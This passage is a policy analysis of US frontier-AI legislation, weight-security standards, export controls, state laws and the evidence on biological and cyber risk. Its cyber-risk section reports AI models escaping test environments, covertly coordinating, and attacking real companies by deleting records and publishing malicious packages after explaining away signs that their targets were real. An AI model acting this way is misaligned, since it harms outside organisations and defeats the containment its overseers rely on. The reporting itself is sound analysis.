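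S. 5616 doesn't specify a level either, but its findings warn that "terrorists or adversarial nation state regimes" could use advanced models. Well-resourced terrorist groups fall under SL3 and state hackers under SL4 and SL5. An SL2 standard would therefore have fallen short of the bill's purpose. SL2 also isn't designed to stop insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level.

CISA could have started from existing government standards, several of which RAND builds into its levels. One is CISA's own model for "zero trust" networks, which check each request even if it comes from inside the company. The model has four stages, and RAND assigns one to each level from SL1 to SL4, in order. RAND puts NIST's rules for contractors who handle sensitive government information, known as SP 800-171, in SL3, and FedRAMP High, the government's strictest general standard for cloud services,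 in SL4. Choosing just one of these standards would have given CISA only part of a level. A company that meets every network standard can still lose its weights to an employee who takes a bribe, and RAND warns that strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another.

SL3 for all covered models, with a schedule for reaching SL4, would probably have been the most sensible requirement in 2025. It would have matched the bill's concern about terrorists, and companies could have started at once. The higher levels take longer. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, proposes a national program to develop the hardware, software, buildings and staff vetting that SL5 needs. The program is meant to give the government the option of protecting models from the most capable states if that becomes strategically important. In May 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*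 presented a first version of a standard for SL5. CISA could now "identify" it under a law like section 7, but no such document existed when the senators wrote the bill.

Mitch and colleagues warn that strict security rules can favor rich companies and slow developers down, possibly to the advantage of competitors in China. They also point out that companies in a race have a reason to neglect security if they expect their rivals to do the same. A common requirement would have removed that reason, and the compute threshold in S. 5616 would have exempted most small companies. The strongest objection is to the highest security levels, which might require a company to rebuild its data centers and sharply limit which researchers can work with the weights.

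### Export controls on weights, 2025 and 2026

A 2018 law already let the Commerce Department control exports of technology with military uses, so the president could restrict the export of models without either framework. In January 2025, less than four weeks after the Romney group introduced S. 5616, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models, whose developers do not publish the weights. The control was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a larger rule on AI chips. Companies had until May 15 to comply, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

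They never had to comply, because on May 13, two days before the deadline, the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule (Reed Smith, 2025). A formal notice was to follow, and officials were told not to enforce the rule in the meantime. The law firm Baker McKenzie concluded that the control on weights "has effectively been removed."

This was the closest the government came to carrying out the Blumenthal–Hawley proposal on transferring models. Withdrawing the rule made it easier for American companies to send their weights to data centers abroad, but made much less difference to thieves, who would have ignored the rule. A rule that keeps weights in the United States can still help a little, because every foreign site that holds a copy is another place to attack.

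On June 12, 2026, Commerce used export controls again, for a different reason. It sent Anthropic a letter ordering the company to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order covered the company's own foreign employees and that it had to shut off both models for all customers to comply. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

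The government has not published the letter. Commerce most likely used its power to inform a company privately that it needs an export license for an activity that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The department had often done this for chip sales to China, but never so broadly. The restrictions did not last long. Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported a partial release on June 26 in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, and Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that Commerce lifted the controls on June 30.

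Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, rather than theft of the weights. Customers who used the models over the internet never held the weights. The episode shows how poorly export controls would work as a security measure. The order would have barred any foreign nationals among the engineers guarding Anthropic's weights from the models they were protecting, but it would not have stopped an American employee from selling a copy. RAND recommends limiting how many people can access the weights and monitoring what they do, whatever their nationality.

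### Security duties in state law

California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that require large frontier developers to address weight security. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an emerging consensus around their shared approach, which requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework. All three states use the 10^26 threshold and apply this duty to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's will follow in January 2027. Illinois will require the published frameworks from January 2028.

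The Illinois General Assembly's text requires a framework to describe how the company secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties." Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds substantially the same core requirements in all three states. The Illinois wording avoids the problem in S. 5616 because it depends on whether the company has released the weights. It therefore covers a model in training, a private model, and a model that customers use online without receiving a copy. The word "internal" also covers threats from employees, which RAND does not expect a company to stop until SL3.

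The states require each company to write and follow its own security framework, but they do not set a minimum level of security. A company that promised SL2 measures and implemented them would comply, even if its models could help a hostile government. The state laws are stricter than Biden's executive order, which required only a report, because a company that breaks its published promises is breaking the law. They are weaker than section 7 of S. 5616, under which CISA would have chosen the standard for everyone.

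The states require companies to report some thefts. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes a reportable incident as unauthorized access to weights, or their modification or removal, "resulting in death or injury." Developers have 72 hours to report one in Illinois and New York, and 15 days in California. Under this definition, a company that discovered a foreign government had secretly copied its best model would not have to tell the state unless someone had been killed or injured. A warning would be most useful before then, while officials could still prepare for the model's misuse. Thefts of this kind may also be the most common, since RAND reports that advanced attackers usually stay in a network for years before being discovered.

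Illinois goes furthest on verification. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether it has substantially complied with the law. The auditor checks whether the company kept its promises but does not have to judge whether they were adequate. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the company may forbid copying and require the auditor to read them on its premises. S. 2938 could have used a similar rule for weights.

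Illinois's fines are small for companies of this size. According to Latham & Watkins, the state can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine would be at most 0.2 percent of that revenue. Under S. 5616, a company that ignored CISA's standards could have owed more than $1 million by the second day.

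## The national security argument and the evidence for it

Both groups of senators appealed to national security but made two different arguments. The rivalry argument is that the United States leads in AI and should keep its technology away from China, Russia and other adversaries. The misuse argument is that nobody, American or foreign, should be able to use a model to help build a biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapon.

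The 2023 framework relies on the rivalry argument. In the text from Senator Blumenthal's office, the section "Defend National Security and International Competition" covers only transfers abroad, not weapons someone might build with a model's help. The Romney group put misuse first, though Senator Reed's office added that American industry should "develop and maintain an advantage over foreign adversaries."

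### Where the two arguments agree and conflict

Suppose an American company wants to sell a Chinese bank a model that is good at accounting but useless for making weapons. The rivalry argument is a reason for the government to stop the sale, but the misuse argument is not. Now suppose the company releases, only to Americans, a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Keeping that model out of China would not stop an American from using it to make one.

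Protecting model weights helps against both foreign armies and terrorist groups, since a stolen model could end up with either. An American lead also makes a safety review more useful, because the government can find a dangerous ability before foreign developers can offer it.

The two problems also overlap when a rival government misuses an American model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that Anthropic called it the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. The group used Anthropic's own service, so it did not need to steal any weights. Anthropic stopped the operation by monitoring how customers used Claude, a safeguard against misuse that also worked against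 a rival.

The misuse and rivalry arguments conflict over speed. Preventing misuse means keeping a model off the market until somebody has checked it, but every week of checking gives Chinese developers time to catch up. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in 2026 the government asked OpenAI to limit an early version of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" while officials assessed it. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9. The export-control order of June 12 had already kept Anthropic's Fable 5 from American customers for 18 days. Officials were worried about misuse, but they used export controls, which are meant to keep technology from foreigners.

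The Romney group tried to satisfy both arguments. They wrote in S. 5616 that the government should address extreme risks "yet also" keep the domestic industry ahead. As a compromise, the bill would limit reviews to 90 days and presume approval, which would "prevent unnecessary roadblocks to deployment," according to *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan "Preserving American Dominance in AI Act"* (2024), from Senator King's office. President Trump's June 2026 order gives more weight to speed. It asks developers to submit frontier models voluntarily for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

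A 30-day review would delay a developer's sales more than its research, because the developer could still use the model internally and train its successor while waiting for approval. The review would therefore shorten the four-month American lead over open-weight models by less than the full 30 days, which is about a quarter of that lead.

### The September 2023 hearing

The findings of S. 5616 cite one congressional hearing, held by Hassan and Romney's subcommittee on September 19, 2023. In his written *Opening Statement* (2023), Romney stressed the private sector's role in keeping America competitive while China "seeks to gain supremacy in technology," but at the hearing he spoke mostly about danger. The transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Advanced Technology* (2023), shows that the three expert witnesses disagreed about how much AI added to the biological threat.

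Gregory Allen described how much easier biological weapons had become to develop. The American program in World War II employed about 4,000 people, including more than 500 highly trained scientists, and officials thought a smaller program would not work. In the 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo completed many of the steps needed to make biological weapons with only a handful of trained staff, although its biological attacks failed. Gene editing has since become simple enough for amateurs to alter viruses. Most of this happened without AI, so Allen's history shows that the barriers were already falling, but not how much further AI would lower them.

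Jeff Alstott of RAND made the strongest claim, saying that existing AI could already help non-state groups cause pandemics with biological attacks, and that without safeguards a lone attacker would eventually be able to kill millions. He worried less about nuclear weapons because someone who learns how to make a bomb still has to get the fissile material, whereas a virus reproduces in ordinary human cells.

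The senators could not check much of this evidence. Alstott referred to close calls in the classified record and to an unfinished RAND experiment whose interim results he could not discuss. Hassan mentioned a researcher who had told senators that his team had spent a few hours and $800 getting Meta's AI to give instructions for a biological weapon. This was good evidence that the model's safeguards were weak, but the senators did not learn whether the instructions would have worked or whether anyone could have found them with a search engine.

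Dewey Murdick, CSET's executive director, was skeptical. He said the information barrier to making dangerous pathogens was "already extremely low" and that other measures, such as screening DNA sequences, were probably more urgent. He expected many of the threats from non-state groups to appear in cybersecurity.

The Romney group largely followed Alstott. The 2024 framework has counterparts to his recommendations for reports on large computing clusters, know-your-customer rules, protection against theft, and an independent assessment before release. He had also asked Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA. Murdick favored screening too, and Allen wanted research to improve it, but S. 5616 does not require screening. The bill's findings cite the testimony about danger but omit Murdick's doubts.

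Witnesses at the hearing gave little evidence for the other risks on the Romney group's list. Hassan asked briefly about chemical weapons, but the only detailed exchange on chemistry concerned new versions of fentanyl, and Alstott said that was not his field. Both he and Allen said nuclear weapons were still hard to build.

### Two experiments from early 2024

RAND published its experiment in January 2024 as *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Twelve main teams, each with three researchers, planned a biological attack while playing groups such as a doomsday cult. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a chatbot. All the teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

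Experts scored every plan from 1 to 9 for its biology and again for its operations. RAND then combined the two scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product, so that a good half could not make up for a hopeless one. A team that scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology got

√(4.50 × 1.25) ≈ 2.37.

The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). No team produced a satisfactory plan.

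With only 12 teams, though, the experiment could have missed a real effect. RAND's figures imply a standard error of about 0.45 points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of

−0.22 ± (2.23 × 0.45), or from about −1.2 to +0.8.

The chatbots might therefore have made the plans noticeably worse or improved them by most of a point. One chatbot also refused many questions, so a less restricted model might have helped more. An extra team skilled at getting around safeguards earned the highest score, 5.24, but RAND found that the biology in its plan came mainly from careful reading of published research. Its score is not strictly comparable, because its plan skipped the formal review that lowered the other teams' scores.

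OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) followed on January 31. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. The biologists' version of GPT-4 did not refuse dangerous questions. Participants worked alone for up to five hours on five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat.

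GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and GPT-4 did not save time. OpenAI concluded that the model gave "at most a mild uplift." It acknowledged that it could detect only very large effects with its sample, and that nobody had established how big an increase would be dangerous.

Both experiments measured what people could write down, without testing whether they could make it. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, criticized RAND for concluding that language models do not increase the risk of an attack when its experiment had tested only planning. OpenAI acknowledged that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat. Both studies also tested models from 2023. Mouton warned at the time that later models might close the knowledge gap, according to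 DailyAI.

By April 2024, the Romney group had expert warnings and two experiments that had not found a clear effect. This was weak evidence that existing models were dangerous, but that weakness mattered less for the framework, which would cover only future models.

### Biological risk: stronger evidence, but not from the laboratory

In 2025 several developers added stronger safeguards against biological misuse because, after running their own tests, they could no longer rule out that a new model would meaningfully help a novice make a weapon. Anthropic did this in May for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI in July for ChatGPT agent. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* lists these decisions among the findings of the International AI Safety Report published on February 3, 2026.

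RAND and OpenAI had looked for evidence that models helped, and did not find enough. In 2025 the developers instead required evidence that their models were safe, and could not find enough to rule out the risk. Their decisions show that the models had improved a great deal, but not that a novice could now make a weapon.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) were more certain. Their RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, concluded that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. The International AI Safety Report, as summarized by Inside Privacy, finds that models can produce laboratory instructions and help fix failed procedures, but that their effect on real-world risk remains very uncertain because making a weapon is difficult in practice.

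Two experiments from 2026 suggest that language models help novices more with biology tasks on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that novices with models were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices without them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues tested 153 novices on real laboratory work. They estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have made no difference.

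Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes biological misuse of its models among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the blocked research could have led to biological weapons. These cases are evidence that some people seek AI help with such work, but they cannot show whether the users would have succeeded.

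The evidence is therefore stronger than in 2024 for knowledge and planning, but still inconclusive for laboratory work. It may stay that way for some time. Researchers who test how well AI helps with weapons, or publish their findings, risk breaking national security laws or treaties, according to ASIS International's account of the International AI Safety Report.

Some of the new evidence concerns specialized biology tools, which fall far below the Romney group's compute threshold. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 23 percent of the best-performing tools have high potential for misuse, and 61.5 percent of those are fully open source. Only 3 percent of the 375 tools surveyed have any safeguards.

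### Cyber risk: much stronger evidence

For cyberattacks, the evidence now includes real break-ins. Besides the Chinese operation of 2025, several developers' models entered real companies' systems during security tests.

On July 21, OpenAI reported that several of its models had broken out of a test environment. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents communicated and worked together before attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents.

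In September, Anthropic added a fourth case and published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The outcomes were:

- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database.
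- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- **An internal research model** broke into other organizations' accounts, but stopped when it realized they were real.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abandon its task.

Anthropic at first treated these mainly as operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models' behavior was also at fault, because they had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When Anthropic simulated part of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment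 in the four cases, and the evaluation group METR agreed to investigate them independently.

Not every incident resulted from a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, during which the model took a series of unauthorized actions.

These incidents are strong evidence of what the models can do, because each of Anthropic's runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours and succeeded against real targets. They are weaker evidence about misuse of a released product, because Anthropic had turned off its cyber safeguards for the tests and found that the safeguards on Fable 5 would have blocked the three cases it studied in depth. A thief with a copy of the weights could remove such safeguards, so the incidents strengthen the arguments for both protecting weights and reviewing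 models.

The incidents also involve a danger outside the 2024 framework. Nobody asked these models to attack a real company, so the incidents are closer to the loss of control that MIRI had wanted the senators to cover. Because the harm occurred during testing, a review before release would have come too late to prevent it.

The tests of cyber ability that S. 5616 would have required before a model's release could have caused similar accidents, because such tests often run without safeguards. The security standards in section 7 concern theft of weights and other sensitive information. They don't clearly require a developer to keep a model under test off the internet, though a law that requires dangerous tests should also set rules for containing them.

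### Chemical and nuclear risks: little new evidence

The evidence on chemical weapons is slightly stronger than it was in 2024. The International AI Safety Report treats chemical and biological weapons together and finds that AI can lower the expertise needed for both by combining scattered information and adapting it to a particular purpose. But neither the 2024 experiments nor the two from 2026 tested whether a model helps people make a chemical weapon, so the size of the effect is unknown.

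The evidence on nuclear weapons has hardly changed. A better model might explain a design more clearly, but it cannot supply enriched uranium or plutonium. The Romney group could reasonably include nuclear weapons because an attack would be so destructive, but it had no evidence that AI had made one more likely.

### The skeptics' reply

Skeptics argue that a lack of information rarely stops an attacker. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over about 50 years, of which only 36, or about 0.02 percent, used a biological weapon. Those 36 attacks killed about nine people in total, an average of 0.25 each. If most would-be attackers fail because they cannot grow, store or spread a pathogen, a clearer explanation from a chatbot may not help them much. Screening DNA orders would then be a better use of the government's time than licensing chatbots.

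The historical record does not settle this question, because past attackers had no expert to ask. Mouton and colleagues attribute Aum Shinrikyo's failure with botulinum toxin to a lack of knowledge about the bacterium. The important question is whether a model can teach practical skill as well as facts. Hong's experiment suggests that models in mid-2025 improved novices' practical skill only modestly, if at all. A trained biologist has less to learn in the laboratory and might get further with the same help.

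The argument about information is much weaker for cyberattacks. A model with internet access can carry out the attack itself, as the 2026 incidents showed, so the attacker doesn't need a laboratory or much skill.

A different objection is that American law does not bind foreign developers. Romney raised it himself at the 2023 hearing, when Allen suggested requiring software makers to build detectable flaws into deepfakes. China, Russia and Iran would soon have the same technology, Romney said, and the United States could not make them include the flaws. Allen agreed but said a rule could stop an amateur criminal even if it couldn't stop a foreign intelligence service.

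That answer works only until an amateur can download an equally capable foreign model. Allen wanted international cooperation but doubted that Congress could count on it. He said that when he worked at the Defense Department, it repeatedly asked the Chinese military to discuss reducing the risks of military AI, and the Chinese military refused every time.

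## Why neither framework became law

Congress never voted on either framework, because neither was a bill. Blumenthal had hoped for legislation by the end of 2023, but he and Hawley introduced no licensing bill before the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

Only one part of their plan came close to a vote. In June 2023, before they published the framework, they had introduced a short bill to stop AI companies from using Section 230 as a defense in lawsuits over generative AI. In December, Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which skips the recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected.

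The Romney group did write a bill, S. 5616, but it took them eight months. They introduced it on December 19, 2024, when that Congress had two weeks left and was trying to avoid a government shutdown. The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, and it did not advance. Romney had not run for reelection and left the Senate in January. His departure made reviving the bill harder, but Reed, Moran, King and Hassan stayed and could have reintroduced it.

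### Would an earlier bill have passed?

The late date is enough to explain why S. 5616 died in that Congress, since two weeks is too short for a contested bill to get through a committee and both chambers. But an earlier start might not have saved it, judging by what happened to a milder bill.

In November 2023, John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act. Vote Smart's *Klobuchar, Thune, Commerce Committee Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan AI Bill* quotes the claim that the bill "protects Americans without stifling our competitive edge in AI." The bill had no licensing requirement, its sponsors sat on the Commerce Committee, which considered it, and they had more than 13 months to pass it. The committee formally reported it on December 18, 2024, the day before the Romney group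 introduced S. 5616, and both bills lapsed two weeks later.

If the committee's own members could not get a bill without a licensing requirement to a vote in that time, the Romney group would probably have failed even with a draft finished in the spring.

### The Commerce Committee and the Senate's leaders

Both groups had made their case in committees that did not receive the bills. Blumenthal and Hawley held their hearings in a Judiciary subcommittee, and Hassan and Romney held theirs in a subcommittee of Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. S. 5616 and later S. 2938 went to the Commerce Committee. Moran was the only senator behind either framework who sat on that committee, and several of his colleagues there had already committed to the Thune–Klobuchar bill.

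The Senate's leaders had their own plans. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, held the first of nine closed-door forums on AI on September 13, 2023, the day after Blumenthal and Hawley's hearing on their framework. His bipartisan working group published its roadmap on May 15, 2024. It recommended at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development and left most legislation to the committees.

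The Senate working group released its roadmap two days before the Romney group's deadline for public comments. The Romney group had addressed its framework to the working group's leaders, so it lost its best chance of getting their support before it had finished collecting advice. The roadmap left a licensing law possible but returned the question to the committees, which for the Romney group meant the Commerce Committee.

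### Republican votes and the 2024 election

Democrats and the independents who sided with them held 51 Senate seats in 2023 and 2024. Even if all of them had supported a licensing bill, they would have needed nine Republicans to end debate. Only three Republicans, Hawley, Romney and Moran, had put their names to either framework. The Republican-controlled House would also have had to agree.

Democrats controlled the White House and the Senate until January 2025, so Trump's return to office cannot explain why nothing passed before then. The shortage of Republican votes is a better explanation, but an incomplete one, because Senate leaders never held a vote to test it.

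The election made a revival much harder. The Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which required reports but no license. Six weeks after Republicans won the presidency and both chambers, the Romney group proposed a law that was stricter than the order and used its compute threshold. In January, Thune became majority leader and Cruz chair of the Commerce Committee.

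According to Bullock, the new administration spent months dismissing concerns about national security risks from AI. Its main interest in the subject was preemption, meaning a federal law that would override state laws on AI safety. Cruz also wanted less regulation. In September 2025, he introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for temporary exemptions from federal rules.

Republicans were divided on this position. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led that effort, and Cruz had been the moratorium's main champion. The vote showed that most senators would not stop the states from regulating AI, but not that they wanted to regulate it themselves.

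### How much did lobbying matter?

AI companies had a strong interest in the outcome but disagreed about licensing. Microsoft and OpenAI supported some form of it in 2023, while investors and open-source developers opposed it. Lobbyists had little need to oppose S. 5616, which would have died within two weeks anyway. They may have had more influence earlier, when senators were deciding which ideas to draft, but that is hard to trace.

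Better evidence comes from October 2026, when Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the main House bill and argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. It would have required the government to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking a model, whereas S. 5616 would have let an official block one after a review, without going to court first.

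Tech companies could help to block or weaken a federal law, but they could not get the one they wanted. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes how the head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association kept campaigning for a single national set of rules after tech companies had lost the fight over preemption in the Senate and in Connecticut.

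### S. 2938 as a test of the explanations

Hawley and Blumenthal's second attempt helps separate these explanations. They introduced S. 2938 on September 29, 2025, with 15 months left in the 119th Congress. The bill replaced the license with a testing program, and in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, Hawley called it "pretty modest." A year later, it had still not received a vote.

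The bill had a mandatory program with heavy fines, so a senator who opposed any new federal duty on AI developers would have opposed it. It also had to get through a committee whose chair, like Trump, was content to let companies police themselves, according to Raw Story. A late start cannot explain the bill's failure, and neither can opposition to licensing in the strict sense.

Bills that went to the Judiciary Committee advanced further. The committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill on children and chatbots. A bill giving victims of sexual deepfakes a right to sue passed the full Senate on January 13, 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). The 2023 framework covered both subjects, so parts of it were advancing while the bill on advanced models was stalled.

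This comparison suggests, but does not prove, that the committee mattered. Protecting children and victims of sexual abuse is popular, and the bills on those subjects did not require anyone to test a frontier model. Hawley and Blumenthal might have struggled to pass S. 2938 even if it had gone to Judiciary.

### The talks of September 2026

By September 2026, AI models had broken into real companies' systems during tests, and Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938. But the leaders were working on a different bill. Thune and Cruz were negotiating with Klobuchar, and on September 10 Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the next week.

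The optimism faded after about a day. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reports that the negotiators were divided over how far to go on safety, though their bill was still the most likely vehicle for action that year. The draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. It would also have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report.

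S. 5616 centered on a power to block models. The bill died without a hearing, but less than two years later the Senate's Republican leaders were negotiating over a similar power. They objected to a license, which a company must obtain for every model, but not to every form of government control over releases.

Whether federal law should override state laws was a newer question. No state had a frontier AI law when the senators published the two frameworks. California enacted the first on the same day that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, and New York and Illinois followed. Any federal bill now had to settle what would happen to these laws. Companies wanted one set of national rules, while safety groups feared losing working state laws in exchange for a weak federal one.

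On September 16, a coalition ranging from Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Thune and Schumer. The lobbying group Americans for Responsible Innovation also signed the letter (ARI, 2026). The groups wanted standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to go further than Congress. They also wanted evaluators to examine models before companies used them internally, but they did not ask for licensing.

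Republicans held 53 Senate seats and needed at least seven votes from outside the party to end debate. A bill that overrode state laws without setting strong federal standards would have had trouble getting those votes. Adding such standards could have lost Republican votes and made it harder to get Trump's signature.

On September 29, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement yet and that the committee could not take up the bill before the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress. He said the delay frustrated him.

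The same day, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. Cruz objected (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). Two of Warner's other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate that week. On September 30, Cruz also blocked Blackburn's bill to let people sue over AI deepfakes (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026).

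Cruz was only partly responsible for the bills' failure. He objected to AI bills from both parties, in 2023 and again in 2026, and he chaired the committee that held S. 2938. But an objection only blocks passage by unanimous consent. Thune could have brought any of these bills to the floor in the ordinary way, which would have taken several days of debate, and found out whether 60 senators would support it. He was trying to negotiate his own bill instead, much as Schumer had put his own forums and roadmap first in 2023 and 2024. Under both leaders, the licensing and testing bills came from senators who did not control the schedule.

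As the election approached, Democrats looked increasingly likely to win both chambers. They had less reason to compromise on a bill in December if they expected to write the law themselves in January. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) wrote in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that the Thune–Klobuchar bill seemed far from a deal. Some Democrats feared that Republicans would use the lame-duck session to push through their own bill.

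They had also begun to publish their own plans. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released a framework on catastrophic AI risks. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes it as comprehensive. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for AI models that "go rogue."

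### A voluntary system in place of a law

While Congress negotiated, the White House built a system that did not need congressional approval. Bullock dates the administration's change of attitude to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. Trump's order on voluntary reviews, Executive Order 14409, followed on June 2, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

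Companies also voluntarily agreed to show the government more of their work. The groups that wrote to Thune and Schumer acknowledged this as progress but pointed out that the agreements reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to."

Senate Democrats complained instead that the voluntary system was unpredictable. In *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), Warner and four colleagues demanded answers about the standards officials used to judge a model's risk. By then, the administration had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models and had asked OpenAI to limit the release of one of its models.

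Warner had already introduced a compulsory alternative on July 21, the Secure A.I. Development Act, which would require government testing of the most advanced models, according to Curi's *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). Developers would have to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release. A company that broke this rule would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day of the violation while its model remained available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026).

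The 21 days in Warner's plan is much shorter than the 90 that S. 5616 allowed for a review, and would suit companies that release models every few weeks. The NSA is also better at keeping secrets than most agencies. But the plan would create a second copy of every frontier model's weights, the same risk that S. 2938 would create at the Energy Department.

Another bill, the American AI Security Act, followed on September 18. Mills describes it as imposing a mandatory requirement, unlike the president's voluntary order. Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that by mid-September members had already introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow. Each bill gave its sponsor an alternative to S. 2938.

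The voluntary system probably weakened the case for a law at first, because senators who opposed regulation could say that the government was already reviewing new models. But it became steadily less voluntary. By December, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues wrote that a law requiring government approval before each release would in effect formalize what the administration was already doing. The administration had ruled out licensing in June, but by December it was operating something close to it, without a statute to set limits on either side.

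### Three new bills in December 2026

Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January 2027. By the first week of December, members had made three serious proposals to regulate frontier models. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released draft text of the SAFE AI Act on December 2. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act in a release dated December 3 and carried by Targeted News Service. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put forward a revised version of the FRONTIER Act.

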